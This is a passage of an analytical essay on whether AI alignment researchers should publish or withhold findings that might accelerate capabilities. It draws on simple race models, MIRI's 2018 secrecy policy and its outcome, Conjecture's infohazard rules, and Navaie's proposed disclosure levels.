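| Cost of secrecy to alignment | Policy | Alignment takes | Capabilities take | Which finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as long | Publish | 9 years | 9.1 years | Alignment |
| Twice as long | Keep secret | 18 years | 10 years | Capabilities |
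| 5% longer | Publish | 9.3 years | 9.1 years | Capabilities |
| 5% longer | Keep secret | 9.8 years | 10 years | Alignment |

The race is close in this example. Alignment would finish first under either policy if it needed 3 years with publishing, and too late under either if it needed 30.

A general rule follows. Let alignment take $A$ years with publishing and $kA$ without it. Let capabilities take $C$ years without safety publications and $C/(1+s)$ with them. Secrecy turns failure into success only when

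$$kA < C \quad\text{and}\quad A > \frac{C}{1+s}.$$

Together these require $k < 1+s$, so secrecy can only help if it lengthens the time alignment takes by a smaller proportion than publishing speeds up capabilities. With Greenblatt's figures, $k$ is 2 and $1+s$ is at most 1.1, so secrecy can't help, whatever $A$ and $C$ are. Leake's conclusion requires a much smaller $k$, a much larger $s$, or both.

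Nobody has measured the gains or the harms of publishing. In a discussion of norms for publishing interpretability research, one participant guessed that such norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%. Another agreed that the effect could be substantial, but thought the damage to interpretability would outweigh it.

The same rule applies to people who expect to do much of their safety research with AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if capabilities advance twice as fast, researchers can use each generation of AI for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. The amount of safety work they finish with each generation is their research speed multiplied by the time available. Publishing multiplies their speed by $k$ and divides the time by $1+s$, so they finish more work only when $k$ is larger than $1+s$.

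### Years or proportions?

People who agree about a paper's effects can still disagree about whether it helps, depending on whether they look at the gap between the alignment and capabilities timelines or at their ratio. Suppose alignment needs 40 more years and capabilities need 10, and a paper shortens the alignment time by 1% and the capabilities time by 2%. Alignment now needs 39.6 years and capabilities 9.8. The gap has narrowed from 30 years to 29.8, but the ratio has worsened from 4 to about 4.04.

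Which measure matters depends on how people hope to close such a large gap. If governments might halt capabilities research while alignment research continues, the paper helps, because the halt can be slightly shorter. If the plan is to expand the alignment workforce, the paper hurts, because alignment research now has to go 4.04 times as fast instead of 4 times. Someone who expects something other than alignment research to prevent disaster may care only about the time until dangerous AI arrives, which the paper shortens from 10 years to 9.8.

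If a paper shortens alignment's remaining time $T_a$ by a fraction $a$ and capabilities' remaining time $T_c$ by a fraction $c$, the gap in years narrows when $aT_a > cT_c$, and the ratio $T_a/T_c$ falls when $a > c$. These conditions are the same when $T_a$ and $T_c$ are equal, so the choice of measure matters only when one side is well ahead.

Some researchers use a more lenient rule and publish anything with a better ratio of alignment to capabilities than the average of current AI research. Almost anything with some alignment content passes, because much of current research is purely about capabilities. Participants in a forum discussion pointed out that this can be the wrong comparison. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous after 100 more units of capabilities progress, and that people must complete 20 units of alignment by then. At the current rate of 1 unit of alignment for every 10 of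 capabilities, they would complete only 10. For things to go well, future research has to average 2 units of alignment for every 10 of capabilities. A paper that contributes 1.5 units of alignment and 10 of capabilities beats the current average, but it uses up capabilities progress that would have come with 2 units of alignment in a future that goes well.

### Work that has to happen in sequence

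In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares objected to the similar defence that research is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He distinguished work that many people can do in parallel from work in which each step depends on the one before.

In his example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year chunks, so 180 competent people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. Suppose that dangerous AI is 26 years away, and that someone offers to complete all 900 person-years of parallel work, but doing so would bring dangerous AI two years closer. This would finish 90% of the research, but the four remaining problems would not be solved in time, because each takes 25 years and only 24 would remain.

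Soares expected close study of existing AI systems to be mostly parallel work. He thought of developing new theories of how minds and optimization work as sequential, and compared such theories to general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry. He argued that some researchers need years alone to rebuild a subject's basic concepts. A field may also need a new generation that learns the flawed concepts when young and finds better ones.

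If Soares is right, many publications help alignment less than they seem to, because they speed up work that wasn't holding it back. But his history also gives a reason to publish, since new generations can only improve on concepts they have learned, usually from published work. Secrecy could therefore lengthen the sequential part of the work too, unless researchers passed their ideas to successors privately.

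Readers also questioned whether alignment has such a bottleneck. One thought that little current alignment work was sequential, and that much of the theory was confused and would benefit from experiments on real systems. Another noted that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, while engineering often goes much faster in wartime, when governments assign more people to it. The reply was that alignment isn't yet engineering, because nobody knows even in principle how to do it, but that thousands of engineers could help once somebody works out a framework.

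Capabilities research may also have a bottleneck of steps that must be done in sequence. If it does, a publication that helps only with work that can be done in parallel won't bring dangerous AI any closer. One reader raised this possibility but guessed that Soares thought few sequential steps remained in capabilities research. Soares's argument needs that assumption as well as the one about alignment. Someone else asked for an estimate of how bad a small acceleration is, because research also affects other things, such as the attitudes of the people who build AI, and these might matter more.

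### A few results have most of the effect

The calculations so far treat progress as a sum of many similar contributions. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined how much different inventions had reduced the computation needed to train a language model. They tested older and newer designs, added some estimates from other papers, and extrapolated to the scale of 2023. Together, the inventions they studied reduced this computation by a factor of 3,360 compared with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced.

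Two changes accounted for most of this. Moving to an early form of the transformer gave a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of training data gave another 3.7. Because such gains multiply, their share has to be calculated with logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 352 + \ln 3.7}{\ln 3360} \approx 88\%.$$

Most of the other changes tested gave less than a factor of 2 each. The largest model in the experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, but the pattern fits the common view that a few discoveries matter far more than the rest.

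This is consistent with Greenblatt's average. Suppose safety researchers produce a tenth of all capabilities ideas, and each of their ideas is as likely as anyone else's to be a major one. They would contribute a tenth of progress on average, but the chance that at least one of the two big changes came from them would be $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. In the other 81% of cases, their publications would look almost harmless afterwards. A researcher with an unusually important result therefore shouldn't rely on the average or on a record of seemingly harmless publications.

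Small experiments can also hide a result's importance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. They estimated that it was about 77-fold at the amount of computation used in 2017. A safety researcher who tests a new design on a small model may see a minor improvement from a design that would help a company with a large data center far more.

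The effect also depends on who reads the result. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that by default nobody does. Turning theory into something that works takes months, so most engineers pay attention only after an impressive demonstration or when the author already has a strong reputation. For this reason, he thought most theoretical alignment work was safe to publish unless it would immediately and directly improve capabilities.

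Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was more worried about a few pioneers who look for neglected ideas long before they become popular. He compared them to someone trying to build the first rocket while everyone else follows the race to build the fastest train. The rocket builder needs heat-resistant tiles and will search obscure papers for them. Wentworth agreed that his own argument applied less to people who already know what to look for.

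AI systems that do research may weaken this protection further, because they can read far more than any engineer. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) gives a small example, in which an AI agent redesigned an image classifier and raised its accuracy on a standard test by 27 percentage points. About four-fifths of the gain came from the first change the agent accepted, and about 5% came from ideas it later found in published papers. Publication probably contributed more than that, because the first change added a feedforward layer, a standard part of the transformer that the agent's language model had almost certainly learned about in training.

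*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. If so, human headcounts will become a worse guide to each field's output, and estimates like Greenblatt's will need updating.

### Publishing is permanent

A researcher can't take back a published result. Even if every copy disappeared from the internet, someone might remember the method and rebuild it. Waiting keeps open the option to publish later, which makes it more valuable than a simple comparison of average gains and harms suggests.

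Suppose a result has a 90% chance of putting alignment a week further ahead of capabilities, and a 10% chance of setting it back eight weeks. Publishing immediately gains 0.1 weeks on average, so it looks slightly better than permanent secrecy. But if a few months of private work would reveal which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a fifth, then waiting and publishing only if the result helps alignment gains $0.9 \times 0.8$, or 0.72 weeks, on average.

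Waiting to publish helps only if the researcher learns something in the meantime. H3's designers used the published paper on induction heads to show how such heads could help in designing a new architecture. Anthropic might not have learned this if it had kept the paper private for a few months. If the researcher learns nothing, waiting only delays the benefits of publishing, and it may also make the research worse because fewer people can criticize it.

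A series of papers can do harm even if each one is harmless alone. One reader of Wentworth's post imagined a researcher who publishes small results for years and then discovers how to combine them into a major advance in capabilities. The researcher keeps the last step secret, but 95% of what others need is already public. Wentworth guessed that publishing 95% of the insights would shorten the time until an outsider made the same advance by only about 10%. Publishing all of them, he guessed, would shorten it by about 20% if nobody gave an impressive demonstration. He offered no data, and his guess assumes that few people are looking.

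### When someone else will publish anyway

Publishing a discovery does less good and less harm if other people are about to make it too. Soares thought this was more likely with mainstream research. He expected unusual research to be less likely to speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, but to speed it up more if it did, because other people might not have had the idea for years. He advised caution with both kinds of research.

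Even a short delay in publishing can matter if people use it well. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, traced much of the disagreement about publishing to different beliefs about whether restrictions work. Sceptics expect another group to release the same thing anyway, while supporters may accept this but want time to prepare defences, as software companies do when a researcher reports a flaw to them before making it public. They also noted the risk that restricting publication could concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy companies and countries.

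*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2019) compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps those trying to prevent misuse. Attackers gain little if they would have found the information anyway or can't put it to use. Defenders gain most if they didn't already have the information and can use it to find a solution that works and spreads easily.

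Shevlane and Dafoe consider what attackers might discover for themselves, but not whether another scientist will publish the same result. This makes sense for a rule meant to guide a whole research community, because the other scientist would be subject to the rule too. If every scientist published because somebody else was going to, they could together release something that each would have preferred to keep private. But a scientist who can't influence the others still has to consider whether they will publish.

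Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the norms of computer security. Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the company responsible can send all its users a patch. AI research may reveal a danger that has no such patch. For example, a convincing imitation of someone's voice exploits the listener's trust, which no company can quickly change.

This framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, so it only partly fits alignment research. The engineers Leake worries about don't intend harm, and the people best placed to use a safety method may work for the same company. The question about solutions is still useful. If a researcher finds a practical way to detect or prevent dangerous behaviour, other developers can't use it on their own models until they learn how it works. Some may ignore it even then, especially if it makes their products slower or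 more expensive. A general explanation of how neural networks work offers no immediate protection. It may eventually lead to some, but engineers may find a use for it first.

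## What does secrecy cost alignment research?

Greenblatt's case for publishing depends on a guess that safety research might go half as fast without publication. People who have worked under secrecy, or watched others do so, describe several ways secrecy slows research. Most of these would affect even a group that never had a dangerous idea.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

Capabilities researchers can often catch their mistakes by experiment, as Chan pointed out, but alignment researchers depend on colleagues to find theirs. Benchmarks now exist for some failures of current models, including deception, but theories about much more capable systems are still hard to test on existing ones. Keeping such a theory secret hides it from most of the people who might find its flaws.

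*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a project where this seems to have happened. In September 2022, Kwa joined a small team at MIRI that wanted to understand idealized forms of goal-directed thinking, with Nate Soares as a part-time mentor. The team worried that Soares's way of thinking would be useful for capabilities as well as alignment. They said little about their work to other alignment researchers because it might spread through the field and eventually reach OpenAI. For most of the year they took up one problem after another, found it intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it. When they finally talked to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher outside the team, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had known about them. The most important was that the team's ideas weren't different enough from those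 of other computer scientists to promise many easy discoveries.

The rules made even small disclosures laborious. As Kwa understood them, members could share their own ideas but needed approval to share anything that came from Soares. The purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thought, so before sharing an idea they would have had to work out which parts came from his, and they mostly didn't bother sharing. Soares later said that he had left these decisions to another team member, Vivek Hebbar, and had tried to tell everybody so. If he is right, the team was following a stricter rule than he had set.

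Kwa also estimated the danger afterwards. He gave a 15% chance that the team's way of thinking was useful for capabilities. If it was, he gave a 15% chance that it would spread despite their caution, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 2% with caution and 7.5% without it. At an earlier stage, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which makes the risks about 7% and 22.5%. All of these numbers are very rough, but a few percentage points could still matter for a project with little chance of success, since its expected benefit was small too. But the team would have learned much sooner from Shlegeris's criticism that they probably had little to protect.

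Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, a shortage of concrete problems, and difficulty communicating with Soares, who met them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from the team because those ideas were close to capabilities insights. Kwa thought the project would probably have gone better if the team had had full access to them, but he wasn't sure.

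### Reinvented ideas

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepted the case for secrecy when he entered the field but turned against it after seeing how it worked in practice. Many times he heard people describe their idea as extremely dangerous. When they later told him what it was, he recognized something that had been in the machine learning literature for several years, with mixed results. He doesn't say what the ideas were, so readers can't check his judgment, but he has a good explanation of how this could keep happening.

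Finding out whether an idea is new takes a long, tedious search, and people who have already decided not to use or publish the idea have little reason to do one. If the idea is old, they never find out, so they come to believe that dangerous ideas are easy to think of and worry more about the next one. Even a careful search can mislead them, because researchers rarely publish failures. An apparent gap in the literature may be an obvious approach that several PhD students tried and abandoned.

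Secrecy also lets people gain status by overclaiming. Someone who claims to have a secret too dangerous to share appears both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can show that the secret is worthless. Millidge compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced asset.

Publishing doesn't automatically prevent reinvention, though. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (the study of the algorithms inside neural networks) keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Much of the newcomers' work is public, but someone who knows the older literature still has to read it to notice the overlap. Researchers who post their work only where their friends will see it may miss the same criticism as researchers who post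 nothing.

Leo Gao argued that capabilities researchers ignore most untested ideas. If so, hiding such ideas often protects very little. He said most of these researchers already have a plan for reaching artificial general intelligence and are busy trying to persuade others to work on it. An outsider is unlikely to change their minds without strong experimental results or a reputation for being right. One reader who agreed with Gao added that so much frontier work is secret that people outside the largest developers can't easily tell what is new. Outsiders who are also too scared to investigate their own ideas can go on overrating them indefinitely. Gao's argument is weaker for the pioneers Steven Byrnes worried about, who may be willing to test a neglected idea themselves.

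Millidge still thinks some results should stay secret. If somebody finds a completely new technique that makes training a hundred times faster, he would generally want them to keep quiet. But he would accept that a result is dangerous only if there is strong evidence that it improves capabilities more than a typical conference paper does, works on real systems at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no particular value for safety. This standard is demanding because somebody has to do capabilities research to meet it, and many alignment researchers would rather not. Under it, Anthropic could also have published its work on induction heads, which was meant to help with safety and had not yet improved anybody's architecture.

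### Newcomers who are afraid to publish

Newcomers to the field have the most to gain from criticism, but they may also be the most reluctant to ask for it. In 2023, a newcomer to alignment posted advice on how to decide whether research was safe to publish. The author had noticed that people, including the author, make inconsistent excuses. While developing an idea, they think it could make a difference to alignment, but when they want to post it, they tell themselves it probably isn't good enough to do any harm.

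Neel Nanda replied that the second thought is usually correct. He said that believing your work might matter is motivating, but early work is very likely to be wrong, and people improve by being wrong repeatedly. He had seen newcomers greatly overestimate the harm they could do, become anxious, and get stuck, which made them more likely to leave the field. The author had suggested a short assessment followed by a check with someone more experienced. Nanda objected that the assessment involved ridiculously hard questions about indirect effects, which he struggled to answer for his own work. He also said he would write fewer blog posts if he had to run each one past a senior researcher.

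The author pointed out that a mistaken publication can't be undone. Nanda answered that almost any comment on the internet is irreversible too, so what matters is the likely size of the harm. Another participant was quite worried that alignment researchers had already accelerated AI, but agreed with Nanda about beginners. They were more concerned about people who had been in the field for years and had found a way to make progress on the central problems.

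The author later added a note to the post withdrawing much of its advice, explaining that they had been too new to judge what was dangerous and that their determination never to advance capabilities even slightly had held back their own progress. They still opposed publishing research that blatantly advances capabilities. This is one person's experience, but it closely fits Nanda's description, and people discouraged enough to leave are unlikely to have written about it.

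Publication review can also deter experienced researchers before they even begin. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review affected which projects people were willing to start, because they questioned putting so much time into work if they expected the company to block the paper. The reviewers were mostly concerned with how research would look, not with whether it was dangerous. But any policy that leaves researchers unsure of approval could have the same effect, and the loss is hard to see because the research is never done.

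### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI has tried secrecy more openly than most alignment groups. In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told the news site Axios that the step would be useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

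The policy mainly covered research that MIRI had begun in 2017. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, adjusting the network's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent and easier to align from the start. Soares called the broader aim "deconfusion", by which he meant being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

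He thought it was very hard to predict whether such insights would help capabilities, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation. It makes results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers any faster, so anyone who discovered something like it for alignment should spread it widely. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. An alignment insight of that kind might lead to powerful systems years later. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind it would find, so Soares concluded that it should be prepared to delay publication, perhaps for a very long time.

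Soares also claimed, more surprisingly, that secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. Many of them flinched away from ideas whose possible uses they hadn't yet considered, and he believed that these might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out. The new policy let them tell a colleague about an idea first and decide later whether to make it public. Soares wanted to give them somewhere safe to think. Critics such as Gao agree that fear of dangerous thoughts does a lot of damage, but they think people should be less afraid.

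Soares also thought that MIRI's half-finished ideas were of little use to others and took a long time to explain. He compared them to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic effects but couldn't express them mathematically. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce them to a few equations. But Maxwell, as Soares explains, got there by reading Faraday's work. If Faraday had shared it only with a small group, someone in that group would have had to work out the equations.

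Soares expected MIRI's secrecy policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get outside criticism, and show donors that its work deserved support. It would also help other researchers less and have to spend effort keeping secrets. He still predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's own research overall. If secrecy had the same effect across the whole field, it would be the better policy even if publishing did nothing for capabilities. But Soares predicted only the effect on MIRI, and he wasn't very worried about what other researchers would lose.

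At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) included a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. They gave up partly because progress was too slow for the time they thought was left.

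Soares doesn't list secrecy among the possible causes, and the failure doesn't show that it was to blame. Replacing the foundations of machine learning is extremely ambitious, and an open project might have failed just as quickly. But the result doesn't support the prediction that secrecy would speed the work up. It also gave Clark less data than he might have hoped for. When MIRI announced the policy, it said it wouldn't distribute the technical details anytime soon, and without them nobody outside MIRI can tell which of Soares's explanations is right or avoid repeating the same mistakes.

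### Secrets between colleagues

Jessica Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account describes the secrecy before the public announcement. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she writes that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to expect powerful AI sooner. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to MIRI.) Many of her colleagues had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their work, since a person with a secret project might have to admit that it was secret. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. She also says people discouraged her from writing a post about when advanced AI might arrive, because discussing the subject could make it arrive sooner.

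Taylor argued in a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), that MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of reasonable progress, which is a losing strategy for an organisation that wants alignment to advance faster than capabilities. People constantly urged her to consider the harm of publishing, but not the harm of concealing information. She also couldn't judge whether so much secrecy was necessary, because the relevant information was secret too.

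For example, Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed for artificial general intelligence were probably already public and just had to be put together. He wouldn't say how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself. Soares has replied that he didn't mean to call this likely and didn't expect either of them to produce a working design. Taylor thought her interpretation had been reasonable. She also pointed out that people can sometimes prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it, as mathematicians did in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries when they used secret methods to win public contests. By her account, nobody at MIRI offered a comparable demonstration.

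Soares said he felt misunderstood in several of her claims. Other readers argued about the rule itself. One thought it made no sense for colleagues who all took the danger seriously to keep secrets from each other, because they would need to talk freely to have any advantage over the rest of the world. Another replied that armies and intelligence agencies keep secrets among colleagues all the time. Even trustworthy people sometimes reveal things by accident, so a careful organisation tells them only what they need for their work.

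The two readers describe opposite sides of a trade-off. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is $1 - 0.98^3$, or about 6%, if 3 people know it, and about 33% if 20 people do. But 20 people can form 190 pairs who might notice a mistake or a useful connection by talking, while 3 people can form only 3. An army can give up those conversations more easily when it already knows what it wants each person to do, but researchers who are still trying to find the right question may need most of them.

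Secrecy can also harm the people who keep the secrets. Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and believes that MIRI's secrecy contributed to it, because her job involved thinking about terrifying possibilities that she mostly couldn't discuss. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, mainly blamed the influence of a social circle outside the organisation, and Taylor disputes his account. Forum posts can't settle the cause of one person's illness. But someone who had done classified work for an American company described a similar problem. Employees had to report any mental health trouble to the security office but could lose their clearance for doing so, which gave them a strong reason to keep quiet.

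### Can a closed group criticize itself?

An organisation can get criticism without publishing its work. Chan, who disagreed with Leake's call for near-total secrecy, still recommended that researchers form high-trust groups, share results there first, and consider the side effects before releasing them more widely, perhaps in stages. MIRI's experience is some evidence that colleagues can provide useful criticism. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in small rural groups. MIRI reported that they got feedback faster and changed direction more often, and that the biggest change was to move away from the research begun in 2017. MIRI had noticed its own failure while working as a closed organisation, although this took about three years.

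Millidge doubts that trusted groups can do enough. Their members would soon be overloaded with requests to judge other people's secrets, and a young field's trusted experts are unlikely to produce most of the insights it needs. He points out that Einstein made his first great discoveries as a patent clerk, and would have had nothing to build on if a few elite universities had kept theoretical physics to themselves. Similarly, if only the machine learning experts of 2012 had been allowed to see later advances, most people who have since contributed would never have entered the field.

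Some readers thought this underrated small groups. One argued that a few people often find a field's central idea and many others then work out its consequences. Another gave the example of Claude Shannon, who seems to have developed most of information theory by himself and surprised nearly everyone. A sceptic replied that a 1928 paper by Ralph Hartley had already laid some of the groundwork. Even if Shannon worked mostly alone, the example doesn't help an organisation decide whom to trust, because his theory was unexpected. Secrecy does less harm if the right people happen to be inside the organisation, but the organisation can't know that in advance.

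Secrecy may also be justified even if it hinders research. Leake accepted that alignment would be harder to solve if researchers stopped communicating in public, but thought this was still better than helping capabilities researchers every day. That position is coherent, and the anecdotes about MIRI can't refute it. But they do suggest that a secrecy policy hinders research from the first day, whether or not the group ever discovers anything dangerous.

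Kwa suggested working openly until a project starts to produce impressive results, and only then going private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so there would be some warning. One of Taylor's readers had given the best reason for being secretive from the start. By the time people know they have a dangerous secret, it may be too late to set up a policy for keeping it, so they should practise while they have little to hide. But that is also when their ideas are weakest and they most need criticism.

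## How can a risky result be shared in part, and who decides?

Most researchers who worry about exfohazards want something between MIRI's near-silence and full publication. An alignment company published its internal rules in 2022, interpretability researchers got some advice in 2023, and a 2026 paper proposes a code for the whole field. The three differ most in who has to agree before a result can be shared more widely.

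### From private document to conference

Hobbhahn and Chan described four ways to publish, each with more readers than the last. A researcher can send a private document to a few people who would benefit from the result and can keep it confidential, though this usually leaves out newcomers. Anyone can read a post on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, but Hobbhahn and Chan thought a larger share of its readers would care about alignment than at any other public venue. Academics rarely count even a good blog post as research, so a researcher who wants their recognition has to put a paper on arXiv, an online archive. A leading conference brings more prestige and the most mixed readership.

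They advised sharing a result first with a few trusted people and organisations if it could advance capabilities a lot, and publishing it widely if it couldn't. Foundational insights worried them most, because these can change how engineers design and train models. Tools for detecting something inside a network seemed less risky, and one more example of a familiar mechanism carried very little risk. They also suggested asking who needs to read a result. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, while wider publication mainly helps build the field and the author's career.

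Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, pointed out that many techniques for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. He thought it might be especially important to publish those.

Authors can't fully control who reads their work. A forum post by Neel Nanda circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. The proportion of readers who work on alignment can also be a misleading guide to risk. Suppose 1,000 people read a forum post and 600 of them work on alignment, while 10,000 people read a conference paper and 1,000 of them do. The forum post has a much higher proportion, but its 400 other readers may be enough if only one engineer needs to see how to use the idea.

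The author makes all these choices. Hobbhahn and Chan recommended asking somebody more senior in doubtful cases, but nobody has to agree before the author posts.

### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a London company founded to work on alignment, wrote mandatory rules for its staff. The rules covered only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and explicitly excluded anything merely bad for the company's reputation. Examples of covered information ranged from code that trains networks faster to the news that the company was interested in a published technique for doing so. Bostrom calls this kind of news an attention hazard.

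Conjecture argued that trust does not scale. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% at 90%. Conjecture concluded that anything the whole company knew would leak. That doesn't follow if each person is 99% reliable, but an employer can't easily tell how reliable its employees are.

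Every project therefore had one of three levels: secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, and the list could include outsiders. Staff could discuss a private project with particular groups, such as everyone at another alignment organisation, but the company discouraged this level because its boundaries were vague. Staff could discuss a public project with anyone.

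The company classified whole projects because people can't keep track of a hundred separate secret ideas. This meant staff also had to hide the harmless parts of a secret project, so the people who knew a secret could agree to "whitelist" particular facts, which then became private instead of secret.

An "infohazard coordinator" had access to everything. This was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, and the policy named three successors in order. When a project began, Leahy and its leader discussed what it covered, what people had already written down, who knew about it and who needed to. Anyone could ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities were supposed to start as secret. Making one more open was much harder:

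| Change | Who had to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and usually the project leader |
| Adding a person to a secret project | The members, with the coordinator deciding if anyone objected and able to veto even a unanimous choice |

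The company was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano and John Wentworth, among others, as the trusted outsiders, but none had confirmed when it published the policy.

Staff signed nondisclosure agreements, and the penalty for a deliberate leak was immediate dismissal, even for executives. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, unless he was the suspect. The company promised to be lenient about mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

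Keeping secrets took a lot of work. Staff were supposed to share them in speech rather than in writing, remember that Google Docs keeps deleted text, and avoid confiding in romantic partners. If someone at a social event described an idea related to a secret project, an employee could listen but not discuss the project, even if the two might never meet again. This rule prevents leaks, but also the kind of conversation in which Shlegeris showed Kwa's team at MIRI what was wrong with its ideas.

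Conjecture also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its employees, because they socialized mostly with colleagues and talked mostly about work. It regarded this as a security problem too, since a lonely or stressed person is more likely to reveal secrets. Possible remedies, which the company didn't promise to adopt, included giving people some work they could discuss and letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project without the technical details.

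It published the policy partly in the hope that organisations with similar rules could speak more freely to each other. In 2023 it said that many people had expressed support but no other organisation had publicly committed to anything similar. Critics that year called the policy a fairly standard way to divide up research, like the rules at hedge funds or on classified projects. They worried that only the chief executive could see everything the company was doing. Employees who don't know what their colleagues are working on can't judge whether their employer is speeding up dangerous AI. The company also withheld details of its main research programme at the time, which made this hard for outsiders to assess too.

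In March 2026 Leahy announced that the company was closing. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy prevented harm, because they wouldn't hear about a dangerous idea that stayed secret.

### Withholding results on the record

Keivan Navaie, an academic at Lancaster University, is more worried that researchers will use "infohazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they like. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for safety research, including openness, independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Researchers may withhold dangerous or commercially confidential material, but they have to say that they are doing so and why. There are four levels of disclosure:

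| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, evaluation methods and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without the prompts, model weights or attack details that could advance capabilities |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted outsiders who accept conditions on its use |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

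Navaie compares this to how drug companies keep manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Doctors can then judge the evidence without learning how to make the drug.

Each restriction needs approval from a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. If the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer if it claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive behaviour. Claims that companies or governments use to justify deploying a system require a permanent body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical experiments.

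The committee signs a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how likely the harm is and how bad it would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the risk enough
- which level of disclosure applies
- when, or under what conditions, somebody will reconsider the decision

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the kinds of material withheld, the level, the review date and the signers' names. Anyone may challenge the restriction, the committee's independence, or a failure to lift the restriction on time. Challenges go to a new committee, at least half of whose members must have had no part in the original decision.

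This would make it much harder to hide a blunder by calling it an infohazard. The form covers only misuse, but a committee could easily widen it to cover engineers who mean no harm. The comparison with drugs has a deeper problem. A drug trial can show that a medicine works without revealing how to make it, but in interpretability, an explanation of how a network works may be both the evidence that a safety tool is reliable and the information that helps a capabilities researcher. Redacting the explanation would then remove some of the evidence for the tool.

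Navaie tested the scoring system for the eight principles on eight influential papers, including Christiano's 2017 paper on RLHF and the InstructGPT paper, but did not test the procedure for deciding what to withhold. Each paper received 0, 1 or 2 points per principle, for absent, partial or full compliance. One author did most of the scoring. A second person independently scored three of the papers and gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases (83%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance, was 0.79. This is fairly high but very uncertain with so few scores.

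Navaie acknowledges that the papers were not a representative sample and that the scoring was in-house. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in all four groups of papers, but the published averages are 0.75, 0, 1 and 1. Only two principles, full reporting and uncertainty accounting, scored zero in every group.

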